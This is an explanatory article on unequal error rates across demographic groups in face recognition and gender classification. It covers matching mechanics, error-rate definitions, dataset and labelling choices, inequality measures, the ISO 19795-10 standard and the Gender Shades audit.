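# Unequal error rates across demographic groups in computer vision: evidence, surveys and causes

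## How face recognition works and how its errors can differ between groups

Face recognition is software that judges whether two images show the same person. It is a form of computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images, and is used in phone unlocking, automated passport gates and police cameras. Every face recognition system makes mistakes, and many have higher error rates for women than for men, or for people born in one part of the world than for people born in another. Researchers call such a difference a demographic differential. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms. In its explanatory slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering.

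### Detection, classification and matching

A claim about unfair "face recognition" may concern any of three tasks. Face detection locates faces in an image. Face classification assigns a face to a category, such as gender or age, without identifying the person. Face matching checks whether two images show the same person, which is the usual technical meaning of face recognition.

People often cite results about one task as if they were about another. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's large study of demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of gender classification. Both studies had found poor accuracy on black women, but neither had tested a matching algorithm. The complaint is fair, because the two tasks differ. A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks from categories that its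 designers fixed in advance, whereas a matching algorithm compares two photographs and has no built-in list of categories or people. One program could classify black women's gender poorly while another matched their photographs well, or the reverse. A gap in classification therefore doesn't measure a gap in matching, but it is a good reason to test for one, and Grother and colleagues did treat the earlier studies as a warning.

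The confusion persists in a 2026 briefing on police use of face recognition from POST, the UK Parliament's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which labels the matching step "classification". The briefing also cites 2018 research suggesting that face recognition performs better on male faces, but it doesn't name the research, so readers cannot check which task the researchers tested.

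Detection comes before the other two, so a detection failure affects them as well, as does a camera failure. Grother and colleagues give the example of a camera whose field of view is too narrow, so it cuts off the top of a tall person's head. The system may then reject the photograph at almost any stage, and someone counting rejections at the gate could easily blame the matching algorithm for a problem caused by the lens.

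### From a photograph to a decision

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used training method, and its steps are typical. Software finds five points on the face and uses them to crop the picture to a standard 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable settings, then turns the picture into a list of 512 numbers, called a feature vector, an embedding or a template. Nobody chose what each number stands for, and no entry gives the width of the nose, for example. The numbers represent the face together.

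To compare two faces, the software compares the lists of numbers that represent them. In ArcFace, each list defines a direction, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the score is at or above a preset threshold.

The network learns to produce useful numbers by training on photographs labelled with people's identities. One of the training sets that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. During training, the network has an extra final layer that stores one reference direction for each person. The training procedure feeds in a photograph, compares the resulting list of numbers with these directions, and adjusts the network's settings to move the list towards the right person's direction and away from everyone else's. ArcFace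 adds 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the list and the right person's direction, so the list has to be closer to that direction than correct identification alone would require before the adjustments stop. After millions of photographs, the lists for one person are close together and those for different people are far apart.

Engineers then discard the final layer, because it can't identify anyone outside the training set, and keep the part that produces the 512 numbers. That part works on new people because the network can only tell 85,000 people apart, across changes in pose and lighting, by learning features that distinguish faces in general. Little in this method is specific to faces, and *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) applies it to recordings of heartbeats.

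A similarity score is a number on a scale chosen by the developer, not a probability. The scale may run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns that the meaning of a threshold often changes between versions of the same product. The threshold of 0.6 that POST reports for some police systems therefore does not mean 60 per cent certainty, and only test results for both products could show whether it is laxer than another product's 0.8. Within one system, though, the threshold is normally the same for everybody, because the system usually cannot adjust it according to who is in the picture.

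### Four error rates

Matching systems do two jobs, each with its own pair of error rates. One-to-one verification compares a face with a claimed identity, as when unlocking a phone. One-to-many search compares a face with every image in a database or watchlist, as when a football stadium checks arriving fans against a list of banned supporters.

| Rate | What it measures | Everyday example of the error | Who bears the cost |
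|---|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of one-to-one comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares matches | A stranger picks up a phone and it unlocks | The phone's owner |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of one-to-one comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects | The phone stays locked when its owner looks at it | The owner, who has to try again |
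| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for a person who is not in the database that still return a candidate | A fan resembles someone on the stadium's banned list | The fan, whom stewards turn away |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Share of searches for a person who is in the database that return that person | A camera at a boarding gate misses a booked passenger, which lowers the TPIR | The passenger, who has to show papers instead |

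TPIR is the only one of these that counts successes. Grother and colleagues prefer to report its complement, the miss rate, because a TPIR in the high nineties, such as a vendor might quote, can obscure large differences in errors. When TPIR falls from 98.5 to 97 per cent, the miss rate doubles from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. If the same threshold applies to everyone, a group whose scores run high for both same-person and different-person pairs will have more false positives and fewer false negatives than other groups. Saying that a system works worse on one group is therefore incomplete without specifying the type of error.

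The false positive rate also depends on the denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were true, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. The ten false alerts are about 0.5 per cent of all alerts. To get 0.0003 per cent, they must be divided by more than three million, presumably the number of faces the cameras scanned.

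### Why small differences in score make large gaps

Suppose that scores between different people follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the operator sets the threshold to give an FMR of 0.00003, or 3 false matches in every 100,000 comparisons. (NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses the same overall rate for its false positive tables.) The threshold is then 4.01 standard deviations above the average, because only 0.00003 of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. If a group's scores have the same spread but a slightly higher average, a larger share of them exceeds the threshold, so the group has a higher FMR.

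| Group's average score | Distance to the threshold | FMR | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.01 standard deviations | 0.00003 (1 in 33,000) | 1 |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 3.51 | 0.00022 (1 in 4,500) | about 7 times |
| One standard deviation higher | 3.01 | 0.0013 (1 in 770) | about 43 times |

A difference of half a standard deviation is small. The two curves mostly overlap, and if one different-person score is drawn at random from each group, the score from the higher-scoring group is larger only about 64 per cent of the time. But false matches come from the far upper tail, where a normal curve falls by a larger factor with each further step, so a small shift multiplies the share of scores above the match threshold.

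The ratio between two groups' FMRs therefore means little without the threshold used. For the same algorithm and faces, the half-step shift gives about 3 times as many false matches when the threshold is two standard deviations above the baseline average, but about 10 times as many when it is set for an FMR of one in a million. At that stricter threshold, the full-step shift gives about 87 times as many. A group can also have a higher FMR without a higher average score. If its scores spread 10 per cent more widely around the same average, its FMR at the original threshold is more than 4 times the baseline.

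Real scores do not follow a normal curve exactly. Twins and siblings, for instance, add extra high scores to the tail. The calculation therefore illustrates a mechanism and does not predict any product's error rates. The mechanism fits NIST's description of false positive differentials, which arise when an algorithm's similarity scores for one group are shifted relative to another's, and which appear even in good photographs. False negatives depend much more on the photograph. Poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, can make two images of the same face look different.

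A shift in scores also tends to multiply false negatives by less than false positives, because false negatives usually happen nearer the middle of the curve. At an FNMR of 1 in 100, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average same-person score, and a group whose scores run half a standard deviation lower has about 3.4 times as many false rejections, rather than 7 times as many. This may partly explain why NIST has measured much larger gaps in false positives than in false negatives.

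### How false positives grow with the database

A search for someone who is not in the database comes back empty only if every single comparison stays below the threshold. With N people in the database, and treating the comparisons as independent, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

where the approximation holds as long as N × FMR is small. In that range a database ten times larger gives roughly ten times the FPIR. NIST works the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is 1 in 2,000, which sounds negligible until 10,000 people visit in a day and staff have to look into 5 false alarms. With 5,000 cheats on the list they would have about 50.

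The same formula applies to a search against a watchlist of 1,000 people, all from the same group as the person on camera. At the threshold that gave the baseline group an FMR of 0.00003, about 3 per cent of innocent passers-by in that group would set off an alert. The figure rises to 20 per cent for the group half a standard deviation higher and 73 per cent for the group a full standard deviation higher. So many false alerts would make the system unworkable, so search systems need far stricter thresholds than phones do.

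A bigger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike of the person in the search photo. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that it consistently shows the best score from a wrong person rising slowly as the database grows, while the scores of true matches hardly change.

The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate one-to-one comparisons, but NIST cautions that a "significant minority" of search algorithms do not work that way. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. Others organize the database in advance as a graph or index and skip most of the comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly flat as the database grows, and the differences between groups can also shrink. Grother and colleagues detected no false positive differential in some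 search algorithms from several developers, including Idemia and NEC.

Even for ordinary algorithms, one-to-one results are an imperfect guide to searches. For each probe image (the image being searched for in the database), a search keeps only the highest score from a wrong person, whereas a one-to-one test counts every pair. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that group differences in one-to-one tests do not necessarily appear in searches. Anyone judging a search system therefore needs results from searches.

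### From error rates to people

A shift in a group's scores causes harm only when a threshold turns it into errors, and who is harmed then depends on more than the error rates. According to NIST, the expected number of false positives for a group in a search system depends on how many of the group's members are in the database, how often they falsely match one another, how often they falsely match people outside the group, and how often the operator searches for them. The false match rates depend on the algorithm, while the operator controls who is in the database and who is searched for.

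The demographic make-up of the database can by itself produce unequal error rates. False matches are more likely between people of the same group, so, as *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) points out, the FPIR is higher for groups that make up much of the database. For example, an algorithm might have the same FMR, exactly one in a million, within each of two groups and produce no false matches between them. If its database held 90,000 people from one group and 10,000 from the other, the FPIR would still be about 9 per cent for the first group and 1 per cent for the second.

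Groups with different error rates can also have the same number of false positives. In a toy example from NIST, a database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the FMR among women is 100 times that among men. By the simple approximation, the FPIR is 20 per cent for women and 0.8 per cent for men, so 1,000 searches of each produce about 200 false positives among the women and 8 among the men. But if the operator searched for 1,000 men and only 40 women, each group would have about 8 false positives, and a tally of complaints would not reveal the difference in error rates.

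How the result is used matters just as much. If a casino uses face recognition to spot banned cheats, a false positive can get an innocent visitor thrown out, but if it is looking for big spenders, the same error can earn the visitor free hospitality at the casino's expense. A false negative delays the airline passenger but helps someone applying for a second visa under a false name. Grother and colleagues note that impostors almost never try to get through some access-control systems, so only the false negative rate matters there in practice.

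Investigators often set no threshold and instead look through a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as the top 50. Every search for a person who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong candidates, whatever that person's group. The FPIR is therefore 100 per cent for everybody, and Grother and colleagues call the algorithm's false positive differential immaterial. This is right about the number of wrong candidates but doesn't account for how convincing they look, and a large database puts closer lookalikes at the top of the list. A human reviewer then decides, and the studies that Grother and colleagues cite found that people often compare faces poorly and that their accuracy varies with their own sex and race and with those of the faces they compare.

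## Choosing the groups, the test images and the measure of inequality

To measure a gap in error rates, researchers have to sort people into groups, choose test photographs, and summarize the groups' error rates in a measure of inequality. Each choice affects the result, so the same algorithm's error rates can look nearly equal or very unequal.

### Labels for people

Photographs don't come labelled with a person's ethnic group, so researchers use whatever substitute is available. Every substitute mixes up ancestry or appearance with something else.

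| Label | How researchers get it | What it mixes up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported ethnicity | The person picks a category | Ancestry with culture, family history and the options on the form |
| Country of birth | Passport or visa records | Appearance with migration history and local habits of taking official photographs |
| Annotators' guess | Strangers look at a photograph | A person's background with lighting, hairstyle and the annotators' expectations |
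| Skin tone rated from a photograph | Annotators compare the skin with a scale | Skin colour with exposure, lighting and make-up |
| Skin tone measured by instrument | A device held against the skin measures reflected light | Lasting skin colour with a recent tan |

Broad categories also obscure differences between the groups they combine. "Asian" usually means South Asian in Britain and often means East Asian in the United States. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one matching system's FMR was 2.5 times the median group's for faces labelled Indian, 2.1 times for Southeast Asian faces and 1.2 times for East Asian faces. A single Asian category weighting the three equally would give about 1.9 times, which is too low for Indian faces and far too high for East Asian faces.

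Grother and colleagues had no race labels for their immigration photographs, so they used country of birth. They chose countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ancestry. The same approach would work badly for people born in Brazil or the United States. The mugshots did have race labels, but police officers had assigned them.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the international standard for such tests, advises against working out a person's group from the test photograph (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2024). It gives the example of a lens that makes faces look wider. If annotators judge ethnicity partly by the width of the face, the lens can change both the label and the similarity score. The test will then show a link between ethnicity and errors that comes from the lens.

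Even accurate labels fit some people better than others. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) scored how strongly each face in a dataset resembled its labelled group (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian). The lowest-scoring faces in every group included probable labelling mistakes and faces that could belong to more than one group. They conclude that equal numbers of people under each label do not make a dataset balanced. But the scores come from a classifier applied to the photographs, so ISO's objection applies to them too.

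*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) uses skin tone as an alternative to race, which seems to avoid arguments about ethnicity but still requires a way to grade skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the most common scale in the 1970s to describe how skin burns and tans in sunlight. It began with four types of white skin and later added two for all darker skin, so it distinguishes few dark shades. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a newer scale, which Google released in 2022, with ten shades, including more for dark skin.

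Annotators who apply either scale to a photograph grade the skin as it appears in the image, so they may give the same grade to light skin in a dim picture and darker skin in a bright one. A colorimeter avoids this problem because it shines its own light on the skin. Researchers can then test whether errors depend on the skin itself or on how the camera recorded it. But the person must be present for the measurement, so a colorimeter can't be used for old mugshots or pictures from the web.

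Even a perfect measurement of skin tone couldn't replace ethnic labels. Poor exposure of dark skin mainly causes false negatives, whereas NIST attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity. Many people in southern India and West Africa have equally dark skin but differently shaped faces. Grouping them by skin tone could therefore hide a real difference in their false positive rates.

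Researchers must also report error rates for combined groups, such as Black women. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5 per cent of Black women and white men but only 1 per cent of Black men and white women, and that the four groups are the same size. The rate is then 3 per cent for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, so separate results by sex and by race would show no gap. If instead Black women have a rate of 5 per cent and everyone else 1 per cent, the separate results show a threefold gap, although Black women's rate is five times that of any other group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru designed the Gender Shades image set, which contains portraits of parliamentarians, to make such combined results possible.

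Dividing people by more characteristics leaves fewer in each group. NIST's false positive tables use 50 groups, combining five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Groups this narrow are practical with millions of government photographs, but few university researchers have that many.

### Where the photographs come from

FairFace, a dataset that Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo published in 2021, contains 108,501 face images from the web, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The images fall into seven groups of broadly similar size: White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age of each face. The researchers accepted a label when at least two workers agreed and sent the image to new workers when all three differed. They did not ask the people in the pictures, so the labels record only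 what the workers agreed on.

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) points out that FairFace has no identity labels. This makes it awkward for testing matching, though not gender classification. If the same person appears twice, a correct match looks like a false one, so researchers have to discard pairs that look like duplicates, and may discard some of the system's worst mistakes with them. The choice of cut-off for duplicates can greatly change the measured inequality. On FairFace, the system with the high FMR for Indian faces had a worst-to-best ratio of 8.7 between groups, and a duplicate cut-off of 0.80 changed the ratio to 15.7.

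Meta paid people to take part in Casual Conversations and asked them about themselves. The 2021 version has about 45,000 videos of 3,011 people, who gave their own age and gender. Trained annotators judged their skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. A second version, from 2023, has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, with skin tone rated on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. In both versions, the self-reports are reliable, but the skin tone ratings depend on the picture.

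Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, object that many image collections lack diversity and include people who never consented. Their alternative, Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), contains 10,318 images of over 1,900 people from more than 80 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, which also mentions Meta's earlier fairness benchmark, FACET. Hutiri and Hoag, in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that FHIBE also covers cameras and surroundings, including lighting and distance, so that a tester can check whether an apparent difference between people comes from how the pictures were taken.

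When Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on FHIBE, some were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, which they traced partly to greater variety in hairstyles. A test with only a gender label would have revealed the gap but not this possible explanation. They also compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets and, as Nature Asia reports, found that it contains more self-reported information. They acknowledge that FHIBE was difficult and expensive to make.

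FHIBE's size limits its use for face matching. It has some 1,900 people from 80 countries, or about 24 per country on average, and 24 people form only 276 different pairs. That is too few to measure an FMR of a few in 100,000. The collection is much better suited to face detection, where errors are more frequent and each image can be tested on its own.

Researchers who need more faces can generate them by computer, which raises fewer privacy problems than using real ones. But Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems*, think it is not yet clear how realistically synthetic faces represent real applications. The forensic study partly tested this by ranking groups by FMR. The ranking on its edited synthetic faces correlated at 0.75 with the ranking on real faces (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.93). For synthetic security-camera-style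 stills, the correlation was 0.57. Synthetic faces may help researchers find a gap between groups, but I would not trust them to measure its size.

False match rates also depend on how researchers pair the photographs. Racial Faces in the Wild, a popular test set, deliberately pairs lookalikes of the same ethnicity, while Balanced Faces in the Wild pairs different people at random. A system will make many more false matches on the lookalikes at the same threshold, so false match rates from the two sets are not comparable.

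### How many people are enough

If a system makes no errors in n independent comparisons, its true error rate may still be as high as about 3/n. A system with error rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in n comparisons, and this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So a system that makes no false matches in 10,000 comparisons could still have a false match rate of 30 in 100,000, ten times the overall FMR that NIST uses for its false positive tables.

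Face comparisons are also rarely independent, which increases the uncertainty. Suppose a test has ten photographs each of 100 women from one group. Comparing every photograph with every photograph of someone else gives 495,000 comparisons, and with no false matches the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.6 in 100,000 for the true FMR. But there are only 4,950 different pairs of women, and the test compares each pair 100 times. If two women look alike in one pair of photographs, they probably look alike in many of the others. Using 4,950 as n raises the limit to 61 in 100,000. Even that is too low, because each woman belongs to 99 of the pairs, and one woman whose face resembles many others can produce a cluster of false matches.

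A study with half a million comparisons may include only a hundred people. Careful researchers therefore report both numbers and calculate the margin of error by resampling people rather than individual comparisons.

### Turning several error rates into one number

Take four invented groups with FMRs of 1, 2, 4 and 16 per 100,000, and the same FNMR in each. If the groups' error rates are e₁ to eₙ, the simplest measures compare the worst rate with the best or with an average:

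$$\text{worst-to-best}=\frac{\max e_i}{\min e_i}, \qquad \text{worst-to-mean}=\frac{\max e_i}{\bar e}, \qquad \text{worst-to-geometric-mean}=\frac{\max e_i}{(e_1e_2\cdots e_n)^{1/n}}$$

The worst-to-best ratio is 16. The ordinary mean of the four rates is 5.75, so the worst-to-mean ratio is 2.8. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together, is about 3.4, so the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio is 4.8. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) favours the geometric mean over the best rate as the denominator because the geometric mean includes every group and is less affected by a single group with a very low FMR.

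The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every group with every other:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |e_i-e_j|}{2n^2\bar e}$$

The coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate, and it is 0.51 in the example. With four groups, it cannot exceed 0.75 even if one group has all the errors, so many researchers multiply it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups, to make the maximum 1. This correction raises the example's coefficient to 0.68.

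NIST describes its Gini coefficient as the mean absolute difference across all groups, divided by the mean. Taken literally, this definition gives twice the usual coefficient, or 1.02 in the example, and NIST doesn't mention the small-sample correction. A Gini coefficient from NIST's tables is comparable with one from a paper only if both were calculated with the same formula.

Two other measures combine false matches with false non-matches. Each has a weight α between 0 and 1 for how much false matches matter. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, uses the largest differences between groups, and NIST's Inequity Rate uses the largest ratios:

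$$\text{Fairness Discrepancy Rate}=1-\left[\alpha\,(\max \text{FMR}-\min \text{FMR})+(1-\alpha)(\max \text{FNMR}-\min \text{FNMR})\right]$$

$$\text{Inequity Rate}=\left(\frac{\max \text{FMR}}{\min \text{FMR}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\max \text{FNMR}}{\min \text{FNMR}}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

A perfectly equal system scores 1 on both measures. With equal weights, the example has an Inequity Rate of 4 and a Fairness Discrepancy Rate of 0.999925. The second figure looks nearly perfect, although one group has 16 times as many false matches as another. The table shows how changes to the example affect each measure.

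| Measure | Original rates (1, 2, 4, 16) | Best rate halved (0.5, 2, 4, 16) | All rates ten times higher | Best and worst groups merged (2, 4, 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best | 16 | 32 | 16 | 4.3 |
| Worst-to-mean | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Worst-to-geometric-mean | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Gini, corrected | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.99993 | 0.99992 | 0.99925 | 0.99997 |
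| Inequity Rate | 4 | 5.7 | 4 | 2.1 |

Halving the best group's error rate doubles the worst-to-best ratio, even though it harms nobody. Multiplying every group's error rate by ten leaves every measure except the Fairness Discrepancy Rate unchanged. Merging the best and worst groups (here with equal numbers of comparisons in each) makes the system look much fairer on every measure without changing any of its decisions.

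Small samples also make the worst-to-best ratio unreliable. If a test makes 100,000 independent comparisons in each group, the best group should have one false match on average, but about 37 per cent of the time it will have none, and calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Chance also tends to push the ratio up, because the ratio compares the highest measured rate with the lowest. Even if 50 groups had identical true rates, chance differences in their measured rates would put the ratio above 1.

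### How the measures perform on real algorithms

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested the proposed measures of inequality on 126 algorithms. They used error rates that NIST had published for eight demographic groups in mugshots, which they copied by hand. They checked whether each measure gave sensible weight to both kinds of error, had recognizable reference points such as a minimum and maximum, and still worked when a group had no errors.

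The Fairness Discrepancy Rate failed the weighting test. Its scores can range from 0 to 1, but more than 95 per cent of the algorithms scored above 0.9. FNMRs are usually measured in per cent and FMRs in thousandths of a per cent, so differences in FNMR affect the score far more than differences in FMR. The weight on false matches had to reach 0.99 before false matches typically supplied half of the total. In the invented example, an FNMR gap of one percentage point would lower the score about 67 times as much as the sixteenfold gap in FMR. A buyer who chose equal weights would unintentionally ignore false matches almost completely.

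The Inequity Rate separated the algorithms much better, with values from 2.4 to 26.4 at equal weights. However, it has no upper limit and cannot be calculated if any group has an error rate of zero. Howard and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted average of the corrected Gini coefficients for FMR and FNMR, called the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 and met all three criteria. They wrote the criteria themselves, which makes this result less impressive, but the scaling problem they found in the Fairness Discrepancy Rate is arithmetical and does not depend on the criteria.

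They also warn that people could game the Gini coefficient by regrouping. Three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each and a coefficient of 0. This works because error counts add up when groups merge. Error rates average, so a tester can hide a gap in rates only by merging a high-rate group with a low-rate one, as in the last column of the table.

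A measure of inequality isn't enough for choosing a system, because a program that rejects every pair of photographs treats all groups equally but is useless. Howard and colleagues suggest plotting inequality against overall accuracy and discarding any algorithm that is worse than another on both. This left 9 of the 126 algorithms. One of them, from Didi, had an FNMR of about 0.22 per cent and a GARBE of 0.54, while another, from Intellifusion, had an FNMR of 0.38 per cent and a GARBE of 0.37. Which is better depends on how much harm false matches and false rejections would do in the intended use, which the plot doesn't show.

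NIST examined the same problem in its 2022 report *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (NIST IR 8429). According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST added two criteria to those of Howard and colleagues and found no measure that suited its results perfectly. One concern was that a very accurate algorithm can score badly on a ratio. An algorithm with FMRs of 0.01 and 0.1 per 100,000 for two groups has a worst-to-best ratio of 10, while one with FMRs of 100 and 200 per 100,000 has a ratio of only 2, even though the first makes far fewer false matches in both groups.

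NIST's leading candidate for a measure of inequality was the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups. For false non-match rates, almost all the algorithms had ratios between 1 and 2, but for false match rates the ratios ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. Corsight announced at the time that its algorithm had equal false match rates for NIST's Black and white test groups, among both men and women. The same algorithm's worst false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both can be true if the worst results were in other groups, so it matters which groups such an announcement leaves out.

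NIST's current tables give several measures of inequality alongside the best and worst rates. They also compare the false match rates of people born in East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with those of people born in Eastern Europe. These comparisons matter because a Gini coefficient doesn't show which group has the most errors.

### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in October 2024, covers biometric recognition but excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion. To comply, testers must write a plan before they start. The plan must name the groups, the error rates and the measures of difference, state how large a difference the test should detect, and justify the sample size. Testers must also document how they established each person's sex, and the standard accepts only self-report or DNA analysis.

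For two groups, the standard allows either a difference or a ratio. In ISO's own example, FMRs of 1 and 3 per cent differ by 2 percentage points or by a factor of 3, so the choice can greatly affect how large the gap appears. For more than two groups, the standard offers the worst-to-geometric-mean ratio and the Gini coefficient. It also has clauses on uncertainty and on reporting how the tester managed thresholds. Measures that merge false matches and false non-matches into one score appear only in an informative annex. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) had already described such measures as deprecated in the draft, although Howard had helped to invent one.

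The standard sets no limit on how large a gap may be and leaves that decision to regulators and buyers. A company can therefore fully comply with it and still report a very unequal system. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since January 2025.

### Why separate thresholds hide a gap

Deployed systems normally apply one threshold to everyone. Linghu and colleagues report that most academic papers instead use a separate threshold for each group, chosen to maximize accuracy for that group, and then compare the accuracies.

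In the earlier example, one group's different-person scores were half a standard deviation higher than the baseline group's, which gave it about seven times as many false matches at a shared threshold. If its same-person scores are higher by the same amount, a researcher can make its FMR, FNMR and accuracy identical to the baseline group's by raising its threshold by half a standard deviation. The researcher's paper would then show no gap, but travellers would still experience one at an airport gate that uses a single threshold.

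Some papers avoid choosing a threshold and report the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false matches at every threshold. This has the same weakness if each group has its own curve, because points at the same FMR on two curves can correspond to different thresholds. Biometric Update's *Practical problems in biometric fairness coming ISO standard explored in EAB webinar* describes a talk in which Tiago de Freitas Pereira of Idiap raised this objection and offered the Fairness Discrepancy Rate as an alternative.

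Linghu and colleagues show that the two approaches can give opposite results. They replaced a standard ArcFace network with a larger one and tested both on Racial Faces in the Wild. With separate thresholds, the larger network looked fairer, as average accuracy rose from 95.43 to 95.99 per cent and its standard deviation across ethnic groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 percentage points. With a single threshold, the larger network looked less fair, as the Gini coefficient for FMR rose from 0.64 to 0.88.

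The size of that rise is somewhat doubtful. The Gini coefficients for FMR reported on this image set are all very close to multiples of 1/33, as they would be if 11 false matches were divided among four equal groups. With so few false matches, the result depends on a handful of faces. If the groups had 0, 2, 2 and 7 false matches, the coefficient would be 0.64, but moving two matches to the worst group, to give 0, 0, 2 and 9, would raise it to 0.88. The direction is more believable, because the coefficient also rose on the two other image sets tested, from 0.44 to 0.64 and from 0.79 to 0.87.

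Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, argue for comparing the scores themselves instead of using thresholds. One of their measures is based on how much the distance between the average same-person score and the average different-person score varies across groups. This can reveal differences that error rates at one threshold miss. But if both of a group's averages rise by the same amount, as in the airport example, the distance stays the same and the measure indicates perfect fairness. Rathgeb and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that scores can differ between groups without affecting anyone if the differences lie far from the threshold.

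Separate thresholds for each group are a fair test of a system that will use them. Such a system has to know or guess each person's group before making a decision, and ISO classifies acting on that information as "differential treatment".

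## What audits of gender and age classification have found

The best-known evidence of unequal errors in face software comes from gender classification. In 2015 NIST tested nine gender classifiers and found them 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men. NIST used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of the ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so the results showed very little about Black women.

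### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sit in their parliaments and because most of their people have either dark or light skin. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. They then grouped the six Fitzpatrick skin types into a lighter half and a darker half, partly so that a label wrong by one type would rarely put a portrait in the wrong half. They determined gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

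In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
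| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

People usually quote the result as 34.7 per cent against 0.8 per cent, the highest error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. These rates come from different products, IBM's and Face++'s respectively. The widest gap within one product is IBM's, at 34.7 per cent against 0.3 per cent. Chance cannot explain gaps this large. IBM's product classified as men about 94 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women in the set, which puts its true error rate for that group between 29 and 40 per cent.

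Gender Shades appears to swap the names of two measures. It defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would make it the share of faces labelled female that belong to men. But its figures fit only if the error rate for women is the share of women labelled male. On that reading, Microsoft's error rates of 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men mean that about 61 women were labelled male and 18 men were labelled female. About 505 of the 523 faces labelled female then belonged to women, which gives a positive predictive value of 96.6 per cent. The paper's table lists almost the same figure, 96.5, as the "true positive rate". The 34.7 per cent error rate therefore seems to be the share of darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier labelled male.

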